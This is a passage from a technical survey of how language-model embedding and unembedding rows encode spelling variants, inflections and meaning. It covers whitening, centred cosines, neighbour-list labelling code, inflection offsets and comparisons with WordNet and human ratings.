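Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Golechha and Nandi weakened the original claim in 2024 by showing that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also finds the predicted orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. A better test is whether whitening raises the similarity of concepts that should be related. It does for the directions of English-to-French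 and the two other language pairs that include French.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested the directions in Σ more strictly in *Concepts Whisper*. They used whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs, then repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances along random directions. Whitening with the real matrices beat alignment without whitening in 50.3 per cent of cases, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0 per cent. Any benefit in this task therefore came from evening out the variances, not from the particular directions. The test used hidden states, so it does not rule out a benefit for nearest neighbours in the unembedding matrix.

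Acharya and colleagues also found that, in four models, differences between the rows of word pairs lay more in high-variance directions than differences between the rows of random tokens did. Whitening shrinks those directions, so it reduces the contrasts that researchers studying inflections or opposites are looking for. In the hidden states, the same concepts lay mostly in low-variance directions. The causal inner product predicts this, because multiplying a row direction by Σ⁻¹ strengthens its low-variance part.

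Whitening can amplify noise in the same way. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measures this in the image encoder CLIP, where 95 of 768 directions account for 66 per cent of the vectors' squared length before whitening and 12 per cent after. If the weak directions of an unembedding matrix contain leftovers from training, the nearest neighbours after whitening will partly reflect them. Whitening can also reduce agreement with human ratings of word similarity.

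*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found meaningful features in an unembedding matrix only after whitening it, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reached similar conclusions about Gemma 2B with and without whitening. Whether whitening helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

### How far the theorems apply to trained models

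Nielsen's theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every softmax classifier, but trained models may still have a regular link between close rows and similar predictions. The proof constructs equivalent models by deliberately changing a matrix, and training may never produce similar models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a purely statistical account of a model may be incomplete, because the optimiser also favours some solutions over others.

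The final normalisation also restricts the freedom that the softmax formula allows. In a model with RMSNorm, x̂ has the same length in every context. Suppose two such models give identical probabilities, so that a linear map turns the normalised vectors of one into those of the other. The map must preserve the length of every vector the network produces. If those vectors are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do that, so the folded rows of the two models have the same centred cosines. Stretching the space would require a different architecture, such as one with an extra linear layer after the normalisation. This is a strong reason to fold in the gain before comparing rows, and it makes the centred cosine much less arbitrary than the general theorem implies.

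Real models rarely give identical probabilities, though, and nearly identical ones are a much weaker constraint. Nielsen and colleagues explain that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between distributions, even when no linear map brings their internal vectors close together. Large changes in the logits of extremely improbable tokens hardly affect this measure. If every token has a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

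(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × (KL divergence)

where the logit distance is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors of centred logits. With 200,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/200,000, so the factor in front is at least 100 million. The bound is far too loose to be useful. Two training runs could thus predict text almost equally well and still disagree about the neighbours of rare tokens.

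Evidence for a regular link has to come from trained models. Yao and Xu found that the cosines of rows correlated with the distributions of preceding tokens in all five of their models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* also traces the arrangement of related words in Gemma 2B to how often words occur together in text. Neither result would be likely if the angles between rows were arbitrary. But the ambiguity of raw cosines is also a practical problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* found no gap between related and random pairs in several models until it centred the embeddings.

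### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Listing a token's neighbours in one model | Centred cosine between folded rows |
| Finding nearly interchangeable tokens | Euclidean distance between folded rows |
| Checking whether neighbours depend on the choice of coordinates | Whitened cosine, next to the centred one |
| Comparing contrasts, such as singular and plural | Cosine between differences of rows |
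| Turning a row direction into a change to the hidden state | Multiplication by Σ⁻¹, tested on the model's output |
| Analysing a sigmoid classifier | Raw cosine |
| Predicting which token wins in a given context | Logits from the actual hidden state |

For a general search, the centred cosine is the best default. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change it, it keeps the relative strength of different directions and, in models with RMSNorm, it depends little on arbitrary choices. A neighbour that ranks high both before and after whitening is a safer basis for a claim than one that ranks high in only one list. If a pair ranks high in only one, the two rows may share mainly a few high-variance directions, which whitening weakens, or mainly low-variance ones, which it strengthens. Computing how much each principal component contributes to the pair's dot product shows which.

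## Sorting out spelling variants and inflections

The nearest neighbours of " run" by centred cosine can include "Run", " running", " jog" and "rund", and each supports a different claim. "Run" suggests that the model relates two spellings of one word, " running" suggests that it relates two grammatical forms, and " jog" suggests that it relates words with similar meanings. "rund" shares letters with " run" and perhaps nothing else. Neighbours are evidence about meaning only after one excludes the word's own spelling variants and inflections.

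### Labelling a neighbour list

Five labels are enough for most purposes. Each neighbour gets the first one that fits.

| Label | Definition | Examples for " run" |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Same letters, ignoring case, spaces and outer punctuation | "run", " Run", "_run" |
| Inflection | Another grammatical form of the same word | " runs", " ran" |
| Derived word | A different word built on the same base | " runner" |
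| Shared spelling only | Similar letters but no common base | "rund", " rune" |
| Other | Everything else | " jog", " table" |

The order matters because most inflections also share letters with the probe word, the word whose neighbours one looks up. Spelling variants can be found with string operations alone. *Kronecker Embeddings* removes space markers and outer punctuation and converts the rest to lower case. Finding inflections requires a dictionary that gives the base form, or lemma, of each word form, since no string rule connects " ran" to " run". *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) uses UniMorph, a multilingual database of inflected and derived forms.

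```python
import string
from difflib import SequenceMatcher

def canon(token):
    return token.strip(string.punctuation + string.whitespace).lower()

def label(probe, token):
    p, t = canon(probe), canon(token)
    if p == t:
        return "variant"
    if lemmas(p) & lemmas(t):
        return "inflection"
    if roots(p) & roots(t):
        return "derived word"
    m = SequenceMatcher(None, p, t).find_longest_match().size
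    if 2 * m >= max(len(p), len(t)):
        return "shared spelling only"
    return "other"
```

The functions `lemmas` and `roots` look up a string in the dictionary and return a set, which is empty if the string isn't there. The spelling rule requires two strings to share an unbroken run of letters at least half as long as the longer string. This threshold is arbitrary, so any report of the results should state it.

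Several kinds of token need a manual check:

- Some tokenizers drop the leading space when they decode a single token, which makes " run" and "run" look identical. Reading the raw vocabulary entries and replacing their space markers with spaces avoids this.
- Lower-casing merges " Polish" with " polish" and "US" with "us". Removing punctuation merges "C", "C++" and "C#".
- A token without a leading space may be part of a longer word. Reif and colleagues give the example of "ask", which also occurs inside "task", and count only tokens with a leading space as whole words.
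- One string can be a form of two words. " saw" is the past tense of "see" and also the name of a tool, so a dictionary will label it an inflection of " see" even if the model treats it mainly as a noun.

*Kronecker Embeddings* gives a list to practise on. It comes from a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture and tied embeddings, so the rows are also unembedding vectors. The ten nearest neighbours of "nation" sort as follows:

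| Label | Neighbours of "nation" |
|---|---|
| Variant | "Nation" and a second spelling of "nation" |
| Inflection | none |
| Derived word | none |
| Shared spelling only | "population", "itution", "ation" |
| Other | "world", "avage", "regime", "establishment", "child" |

*Kronecker Embeddings* describes this list as a mixture of morphology and meaning. The labels show that the only forms of the word in it are the two spelling variants. "Nations" and "national" are missing. "Population" could be there for its ending, its meaning or both, and the labels don't show which.

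### Comparing the list with the vocabulary

A neighbour list can contain only tokens that exist. If a word has four other variants in the vocabulary, they can fill at most 40 per cent of a list of ten, even if they take the first four places. With n other variants and a list of length k, the largest possible share is min(n, k)/k:

| Other variants in the vocabulary | Largest share of a top five | Largest share of a top ten |
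|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The number of variants differs greatly between words. Land and Meister report that common English words have an average of 4.2 forms in cl100k, which leaves 3.2 besides the probe. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, so variants could fill an entire top-ten list of neighbours.

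The share should therefore come with the recall, which is the number of variants in the list divided by the number in the vocabulary. If a word has only one other variant, a list of ten neighbours that includes it has a share of 10 per cent but a recall of 100 per cent. Setting the list length k equal to the number of variants n for each word makes the two figures the same and allows a fair comparison between words.

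For inflections, it helps to delete the probe's spelling variants from the ranking before taking the first ten tokens. Otherwise " running" may be missing only because six spellings of "run" rank above it. Each inflected form should count once, however many of its spellings appear, and recall should include only forms that the tokenizer keeps as a single token.

Vocabularies also contain more case variants than inflections. Reif and colleagues found 24,600 English words with a leading space in GPT-4's tokenizer. Ignoring case reduces the count to 17,700, and merging inflected and derived forms with their base words reduces it to 14,300. Case accounts for 6,900 entries, about twice as many as inflection and derivation together (3,400). Case variants would therefore outnumber inflections in many neighbour lists even if the model placed both equally close to the base word.

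### Neighbours of "run" in six models

The broadest comparison of variants and inflections is a probe of six models in *Kronecker Embeddings*, a preprint from May 2026. It uses four families of five English words:

- run, runs, running, runner, ran
- compute, computer, computing, computation, computes
- magnet, magnets, magnetic, magnetize, magnetized
- nation, station, action, rotation, creation

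For each word, the probe takes its token's row from the input embedding matrix, or the average of the pieces' rows if the tokenizer splits the word. It then subtracts the mean row from the matrix and finds the five rows with the highest cosine similarity to the word's vector, leaving out the word itself.

In DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 1B, all five neighbours of "run" are variants, such as "Run", ".run" and "_run". The lists do not include "runs", "running" or "runner". The main score is the share of neighbours that are not variants, averaged over the 20 words:

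| Model | Share of non-variants in the top five | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.65 | no |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.64 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | no |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | no |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | yes |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.45 | yes |
| Mean | 0.54 | |

The mean share of non-variants falls to 0.32 when the average includes only the "run" and "-tion" families, so about two thirds of the neighbours there are variants. The mean for the other two families must be about 0.76. *Kronecker Embeddings* treats this gap as an artefact of split words. If a tokenizer splits "magnetize" into " magnet" and a suffix, the average of the two rows stays close to " magnet" and its variants, which all count as non-variants of "magnetize". So 0.32 is the better estimate for words with a token of their own, though it comes from only ten words.

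Random vectors score 1.00 because their neighbours are unrelated tokens, so a high score is not evidence of morphology. The score also depends on how many variants of each word the vocabulary holds, so the differences between models may come partly from their tokenizers. If the ten words have about as many variants as Land and Meister's average of 3.2, those variants would fill at most 64 per cent of a top five. The observed 68 per cent would then mean that nearly every available variant appears in the top five. Forms with punctuation, such as ".run", raise the maximum somewhat, so the share of available variants that appear may be lower.

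The probe covers 20 English words, has a single author and concerns input embeddings. The three tied models average 0.52, and because they use the same matrix for input and output, their unembedding vectors show the pattern too. The three untied models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, average 0.56, but their output matrices could have quite different neighbours.

*Kronecker Embeddings* also examines its own 124-million-parameter model, using the ten nearest neighbours of 48 words from six families. The share of non-variants is 0.90, and 0.28 of the neighbours appear in a hand-made list of family members. On average, then, only one of a word's ten neighbours is a variant, but for many of these words that could be the only variant in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show that the small model groups words less by spelling than the six larger ones.

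The 0.28 probably includes those variants. Another score, which counts all neighbours that contain the family's root, such as "run", is 0.30. Variants and most other family members normally contain the root. If the 0.28 excluded variants, the two groups together would make up about 0.38 of the list, more than the 0.30 that contain the root. True inflections and derived words therefore seem to fill about two of the ten places, and the rest are mostly tokens from outside the family.

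### Pairs with and without a leading space

The derivation from training predicted that variants share a component for the word's content and differ in a component for their position in the text, but it did not predict which component is larger. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) measured the similarity of one kind of variant by computing the cosines of all pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space, in two Llama 3.1 models.

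| Model | Pairs differing in a leading space | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.369 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.386 | 0.008 |

These are raw cosines, but centring would hardly change them, because the random pairs show that the rows have almost no common component. A cosine of 0.37 is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions and easily enough to make two tokens each other's nearest neighbours, but it is still far from 1. If the two rows have equal length and consist of a shared part and perpendicular remainders, the shared part makes up 37 per cent of each row's squared length and the remainder 63 per cent. The distance between the rows is then about 1.12 times the length of either one. In this sense the rows differ more than they overlap, although both tokens spell the same string.

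The average probably understates the similarity for whole words, because it includes pairs like " ask" and "ask", where the second token is often part of a longer word. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a centred cosine of about 0.5 for "run" and "RUN" in its six models. The vectors in a pair may also be less similar because one token gets more training than the other. Hamilton and Mimno found that, in a 16-gigabyte sample of text, the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers produced tokens with a leading space 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as their counterparts without one.

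Between 22 and 32 per cent of the tokens in the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies belong to such a pair, as do 40 per cent of Gemma's. Both Llama models have separate input and output matrices, but Hamilton and Mimno write only of "embedding matrices". Their figures most likely describe the input side, so the measurements need repeating on the output matrix before they can be applied to unembedding vectors.

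### Clusters of output rows in Mistral 7B

*Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about the output matrix of an untied model. It describes LENS, a system for comparing texts that represents each text with one number per group of tokens. Earlier systems of this kind used one number per token, so a match between two texts could depend on which variant of a word each contained.

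LENS groups tokens by running K-means clustering on the rows of Mistral 7B's unembedding matrix. K-means assigns each row to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. LENS then replaces the original rows in the output layer with these centres and leaves the input embeddings unchanged. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, clusters average eight tokens each with 4,000 clusters and four with 8,000.

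Lei and colleagues report that the clusters group tokens that have similar meanings or come from the same word. After fine-tuning, the version with 4,000 clusters averaged 71.22 on 56 datasets for text comparison, search and classification, and the version with 8,000 averaged 71.63. An ordinary dense representation from the same model and training recipe averaged 71.24. Even 2,000 clusters worked better than the full vocabulary.

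Merging neighbouring output rows evidently removes little that these tasks need. This does not show that the clusters consist of spelling variants, because merging synonyms or inflections would also do little harm when the aim is to compare what texts are about. Fine-tuning may also help the network adapt to imperfect clusters. A language model could not use such merged rows to write, since it has to choose between "run" and "runs". A direct study of spelling variants could count how often all variants of a word fall into the same cluster and compare the result with groups of random tokens of similar frequency.

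### Inflection as an offset between rows

Neighbour lists can miss inflections even when the matrix encodes them very regularly. Suppose the row of every past-tense verb equals the row of its base form plus the same vector t:

w_walked = w_walk + t, w_talked = w_talk + t

Let the base rows have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other and to t. With ‖t‖ for the length of the offset, the cosines are

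cos(w_walk, w_walked) = 1 / √(1 + ‖t‖²)

cos(w_walked, w_talked) = ‖t‖² / (1 + ‖t‖²)

With an offset of length 1, " walked" has a cosine of 0.71 with " walk" and 0.50 with " talked". With an offset of length 1.5, the cosines are 0.55 and 0.69. Once the length exceeds about 1.27, every other past-tense verb ranks above " walk", so a top ten for " walked" would contain no form of "walk", even though the offset is the same for every verb.

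A constant offset also has a consequence for predictions. The log-odds between the two forms are

log(p_walked / p_walk) = (w_walked − w_walk) · h = t · h

If the offset between the rows for a verb's base and past forms were the same for every verb, a context that made " walked" 50 times as probable as " walk" would also make " talked" 50 times as probable as " talk". Grammar produces roughly this pattern, because a context that requires the past tense requires it for all verbs. But verbs differ in how often people use their past forms. " said" is especially common in news reports, for example, so its row needs a component specific to that word. The offset can therefore only be approximately constant.

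Researchers usually estimate t by averaging the differences over many word pairs, as Park and colleagues did for their 27 concepts, many of which are inflectional. LLaMA-2 7B is untied, so their directions for that model describe output rows rather than a shared matrix. The average difference has a property that makes it easy to overrate:

t = (1/n) Σ (w′_i − w_i) = mean of the inflected rows − mean of the base rows

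Here w′_i is the inflected form of word i. Pairing each past-tense verb with the wrong base form gives exactly the same average. A clear average direction therefore shows that past-tense verbs as a group differ from base forms as a group. It doesn't show that the position of " walked" can be predicted from that of " walk".

Evidence for a link between individual words comes from the remainders, (w′_i − w_i) − t. In the idealised example, they are zero for correct pairs and have length √2 for mismatched ones. On a real matrix, one can leave out each pair in turn, estimate t from the others and compare the remainders of correct and shuffled pairs. A second test adds t to the base form's row and checks whether the inflected form is the nearest token. Anyone reporting this test should say whether the search excluded the base form, because adding a short offset leaves the sum close to the base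 form's row.

### Rebuilding word forms from their parts

Reif and colleagues tested whether models can use such sums. They computed an average offset for each type of inflection, derivation and capitalisation, separately for the input and output matrices. On the input side, they replaced a word's embedding with the sum of its base form's embedding and the offset. They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and has the model generate text that shows how it interprets the vector. The prompt repeats a placeholder several times, so a model that interprets the vector as "walked" should continue with "walked".

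The table shows how often the model wrote the intended form. The last column covers words that the tokenizer splits, so none of them had its own vector in training.

| Change to the base form | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B, split words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun plural | 92% | 92% | 93% | 30% |
| Past tense | 71% | 65% | 74% | 9% |
| "-ing" form | 83% | 83% | 93% | 17% |
| Comparative | 40% | 47% | 87% | 3% |
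| Capital letter | 80% | 72% | 80% | 72% |
| Derived word | 31% | 40% | 63% | 0% |

In these input embeddings, capitalisation and frequent inflections are close to constant offsets, but derivational changes such as adding "-able" are not. The model often treated a sum like "walk" plus "-able" as plain "walk". This agrees with the argument from training, which gave little reason to expect a word like " decision" to be close to " decide".

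The scores in the first three columns are somewhat inflated, because the tested words also contributed to the averages. This hardly matters for plurals, whose offset is averaged over about 800 words, but the offset for "-ic" comes from only two words and scores 100 per cent in all three models. The split words are a fairer test but also a harder one, since the model has to write out several tokens from one vector. For Llama 3, letting the early layers process the vector first raised the plural score for split words from 30 to 56 per cent and the past-tense score from 9 to 29 per cent.

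Models with smaller English vocabularies had more regular offsets. The offsets were most regular in Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 8,000 to 10,000 English words, and least regular in models with around 40,000, such as Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 9B. Reif and colleagues conclude that a large vocabulary leads models to store inflected forms as separate items, and that tying strengthens this effect. Alternatively, a large vocabulary may lower the average by adding rare words, whose rows get less training. Comparing only the words that all the vocabularies share would help separate the two explanations.

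*Vocab Diet* also covers four other languages. The ranges below show the lowest and highest scores among nouns, verbs and adjectives, where there was enough data.

| Language | Model | Forms with their own token | Forms the tokenizer splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ALLaM-7B | 41–77% | 14–23% |
| German | EuroLLM-9B | 21–82% | 7–36% |
| Russian | EuroLLM-9B | 63–100% | 21–89% |
| Spanish | EuroLLM-9B | 67–79% | 35–60% |
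| English | Llama 3 8B | 56–89% | 4–35% |

Rich inflection does not seem to prevent regular offsets, though one of the Russian scores comes from only six words. Missing rows are a larger obstacle for a neighbour search, because most inflected forms are split into several tokens and have no row of their own in the unembedding matrix. For Russian nouns, the test could use about 600 inflected forms with their own token, compared with 4,200 that the tokenizer splits. A neighbour list for a Russian noun will therefore contain few inflections, however the vectors are arranged.

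### Offsets on the output side

The Patchscopes test concerns input vectors, so for untied models it says nothing direct about unembedding vectors. For the output side, Reif and colleagues removed the rows of inflected and capitalised forms and computed their logits from the parts:

z_walked = w_walk · h + t · h

They left out derived words and all forms that had failed the input test. They then trained the offsets on about 5 million tokens to imitate the original model's predictions, keeping all other weights fixed. The method removed about 10,000 entries from Llama 3's vocabulary, and the average score on nine English benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1.

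The losses varied by task. The largest was on TriviaQA, which requires the model to write the exact answer to a question, where the score fell from 66.5 to 58.2. On SQuAD, which also requires an exact answer, it fell from 22.1 to 18.5. In the other four languages, the reading task with written answers lost between 2.2 and 5.2 points, while the two tasks with fixed options changed by at most 1.2. To write an answer, the model has to score the right form above every other token, so these tasks test the output rows most directly. Reif and colleagues suspect that the last layers still separate base forms from inflected ones, which conflicts with an output matrix that has rows only for the base forms.

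Errors in the offsets also did more damage on the output side. Leaving out the forms that had failed the input test raised the average benchmark score by 1.6 points when the output side used the sums, but made no difference when only the input embeddings did. Later layers can correct a slightly wrong input vector, but only the softmax follows the unembedding matrix.

The experiment shows that one shared vector per inflection can approximately replace thousands of separate output rows. It does not show that the original rows differ by a constant, because training changed the offsets. In the published version, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) go further and free 10 to 40 per cent of the vocabulary by training small added modules, some of them in models built this way from the start. This is useful for designing vocabularies but is weaker evidence about the unembedding vectors of an ordinary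 model. The leave-one-out comparison of correct and shuffled pairs remains the more direct test.

Research on hidden states makes a shared offset in the output rows more plausible. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They found that when a prompt requires the past tense or capital letters, a key step is often to add a vector to the hidden state. If the same addition reached the final hidden state for every verb, the row differences would need a common component, as with the plural verbs that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied. This evidence is indirect because later layers may transform the added vector.

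In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) show that the regularity can be confined to part of the space. They transformed hidden states of Llama 2 7B with the weights of attention heads that copy literal tokens. In the transformed space, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing". The heads that copy word meanings pick out a different subspace, which suits relations such as countries and capitals. Unembedding vectors might likewise show clearer inflection offsets in a subspace than in the full space, where parts specific to each word add to the remainders.

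### Variants and inflections over the course of training

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that such structure forms near the beginning of training. The first gradient steps suggest the order in which different kinds of neighbours might appear. According to Im and colleagues, rows at first reflect only the directly preceding tokens, which groups past-tense verbs together. In the offset example, this means that the part past-tense verbs share is at first long compared with the part specific to each verb. " walked" should then start out closer to " talked" than to " walk" and move towards " walk" later, as the hidden states come to reflect topics. Tracking the two cosines across saved checkpoints of an untied model such as Pythia would test this directly.

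Longer training does not seem to replace variants with inflections in the neighbour lists. SmolLM2-135M was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion, yet their shares of non-variants in the six-model probe are almost the same. This may be because a model is under pressure to distinguish " run" from " runs" throughout training. It is also under pressure to distinguish variants where their contexts differ, but variants match in everything else, including grammatical number and tense.

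## Testing whether neighbours share meaning

Neighbours that are not variants, inflections or derivatives of the probe word can relate to it in several ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists neighbours for a sample of tokens in GPT-2 medium. This model has tied embeddings, so its embedding vectors are also its unembedding vectors. The table shows parts of five of these lists.

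| Token | Some of its nearest neighbours | Left after removing forms of the word |
|---|---|---|
| "police" | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP, NYPD | a synonym, members of the police, two police forces |
| "Nissan" | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Honda | other car makers |
| "East" | east, Eastern, West, Northeast, South | an opposite and other directions |
| "But" | BUT, Yet, However, nevertheless, theless | near-synonyms and a fragment |
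| "oit" | Ire, mathemat, yip, Sov, theless | nothing recognisable |

Four of these lists look meaningful, but only those for "police" and "But" contain synonyms. The other two pair Nissan with Mazda, a different car brand, and east with west, its opposite. The claim that neighbours share meaning is therefore too vague to test until we specify which relation it refers to.

### Scoring relations with WordNet

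WordNet is a database of English that groups words with a common meaning into sets called synsets. It links each synset to more general ones, called hypernyms, and links many words to their opposites. The Open Multilingual Wordnet adds words from other languages to the same synsets.

| Relation | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The words share a synset | "car", "automobile" |
| Opposite | WordNet links the words as antonyms | "hot", "cold" |
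| Category member | A short path joins their synsets through a common hypernym | "dog", "cat" |
| Translation | The words share a multilingual synset | "dog", "chien" |
| Topic associate | None of the above, but the words often occur together | "fish", "pond" |

Two words can share a category more or less closely. In a hierarchy of categories, the path from "dog" to "cat" has four steps, through "canine", "carnivore" and "feline". A common score for closeness is 1/(1 + number of steps), which gives 0.2 for this pair.

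Topic associates need word counts from a text collection, since WordNet has few links between topics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses a statistic that works well for this:

M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. M is 0 for pairs that occur near each other as often as expected by chance and 1 for pairs that do so three times as often as that, and it never exceeds 2.

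WordNet has two weaknesses for this purpose. The first is that it lists rare senses next to common ones, so a word with dozens of senses, such as "run", is related to a great many others. One remedy is to test only words with one dominant sense. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* starts with 17,566 nouns that have their own token in Gemma's vocabulary and keeps 11,735 after filtering out ambiguous cases. The second weakness is that WordNet directly links only the most conventional opposites. It pairs "happy" with "unhappy" and "sad" with "glad", so a script that checks only direct links will miss that "happy" and "sad" are opposites.

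As with variants, the share of a list that fits a relation should come with the recall.

### Why opposites are the best control for synonyms

A word's synonyms usually rank far above randomly chosen words in its list of neighbours, but that doesn't show that the rows encode sameness of meaning. " glad" also resembles " happy" in part of speech, topic and typical sentence, while a random token such as " carbon" differs from " happy" in all three. " sad" is a better comparison because it matches " happy" in these respects as well as " glad" does and differs mainly in meaning.

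Suppose each row for an emotion word consists of three perpendicular parts: a part of length 1 that all emotion words share, a part of length 0.3 that points one way for pleasant emotions and the other way for unpleasant ones, and a part of length 0.5 specific to the word. The squared length of each row is 1 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.34, and the cosines are

cos(happy, glad) = (1 + 0.09) / 1.34 = 0.81

cos(happy, sad) = (1 − 0.09) / 1.34 = 0.68

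Without the pleasant–unpleasant part, both cosines would be 0.80. With or without it, " glad" would have a much higher cosine with " happy" than unrelated words, whose cosine is about 0. We can tell whether the rows distinguish " glad" from " sad" only by comparing their cosines with " happy".

This test can be run on a real matrix by collecting triples of a probe word, a synonym and an opposite, and counting how often the synonym's row is closer to the probe's row than the opposite's is. If the rows don't separate synonyms from opposites, the synonym should be closer in about half of the triples. With 200 independent triples, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a result above roughly 57 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance. The synonym and the opposite should be about equally frequent. Opposites formed with a prefix, such as "unhappy", belong in a separate group because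 shared spelling can also bring rows together.

The rows can contain information about opposites even if the score in this test is low. In the example, " happy" and " sad" differ only in the pleasant–unpleasant part and the two specific parts. If many pairs of opposites differ in the same direction, the matrix encodes the contrast even though the words are neighbours.

### How much order chance produces

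People easily find themes in short lists of words, so a neighbour list should be compared with lists from meaningless probes. An informal test on GPT-2-large used random vectors as probes instead of tokens. In perhaps a fifth of cases, many of the ten nearest tokens had something in common. One list, for example, contained many third-person singular verbs, the form that follows "she". Most lists were a jumble, and in one of these the cosine between " female" and " alt" was only 0.06.

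The estimate of a fifth is one person's impression, but it shows why a single coherent list is weak evidence. A random vector can by chance point slightly towards a large group of similar rows, which puts much of the group at the top of the list. Mixing lists from real tokens with lists from random vectors, and having someone rate them without knowing which is which, helps guard against wishful reading.

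Random directions also show what cosine to expect by chance. If V rows spread evenly over d dimensions, the highest cosine between a random vector and any row is a little below

√(2 ln V / d)

For GPT-2-large, with 50,257 rows and 1,280 dimensions, this is 0.13. Real rows are not evenly spread, so a stricter control uses random vectors with the same covariance as the centred rows.

Shuffling the rows tests whether it matters which vector belongs to which token. It assigns each vector to a random token, which preserves the geometry of the matrix but breaks its link to words. If 12 per cent of neighbours are category members before shuffling and 1 per cent are afterwards, the assignment matters. However, shuffling also breaks the links with frequency, spelling and grammar, so this difference does not show that meaning is the cause.

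To narrow this down, one can replace each neighbour with another token of similar frequency and the same part of speech, and check how often the substitutes have the relation in question. Shuffling rows only within groups of tokens matched in the same way has much the same effect. Matching for frequency matters most when the probe word is rare.

Lee and colleagues propose a numerical measure of coherence that needs no human judgement. They take a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and count the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance among them. For random vectors in GPT-2 medium, the count averages 605. It is 577 for "police", 599 for "Nissan" and 635 for "oit". Tokens with low counts tend to have meaningful neighbours, though they show this only with examples. The count for "Nissan" is also within one standard deviation (7.3) of the random average.

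### Directions between opposites and human ratings

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as kind and cruel. The ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in the embedding matrices of language models.

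Their ratings come from 1,750 people in the United States, with an average of 24 people rating each word on each scale. Of 360 words, 301 had a single token in the models. For each of 28 scales, Kozlowski and colleagues chose ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between their vectors, after scaling each difference to length 1:

d = (1/10) Σ (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / ‖a_j⁺ − a_j⁻‖

The model's score for a word is the cosine between the word's vector and d. In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlations between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The scores therefore account for 9 to 49 per cent of the variance in the ratings, depending on the scale. The correlations were moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

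A direction built from a few pairs of opposites also orders other words roughly as people do, which is good evidence that opposites differ in a regular way. But some of the agreement may be circular, because some of the rated words, such as "slow" and "calm", also name ends of scales. Leaving such words out would make the comparison cleaner.

The scales also overlap. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of directions have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in a space of that size. Pairs of scales that correlate more strongly in the survey tend to have directions with higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. For example, if people tend to rate soft things as kind, the directions for soft–hard and kind–cruel tend to align.

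Three principal components account for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in the models' scores. Kozlowski and colleagues compare this with 3.6 per cent per component if all 28 scales were unrelated. That baseline is slightly too low, because the three largest components of random scores for 301 words on 28 scales would together account for about 16 per cent, which is still only about a third of the observed share. The first component matches evaluation and the third roughly matches activity, but the second contrasts plain things with vivid ones instead of weak with strong.

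This overlap makes the individual correlations harder to interpret. A direction for kind–cruel could match human ratings of kindness only because it measures good and bad. To check this, one can measure the correlation that remains after removing the good–bad rating from both the direction's scores and the human ratings, or test whether each direction predicts its own scale better than the other 27.

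Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. They shifted a word's vector by 35 per cent of its length along one direction, restored its original length and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites it associates with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to choose "kind". Such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions and reached 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. The intervention changes how the model processes the word as input, so it provides little evidence about the same vector's role in predicting that word.

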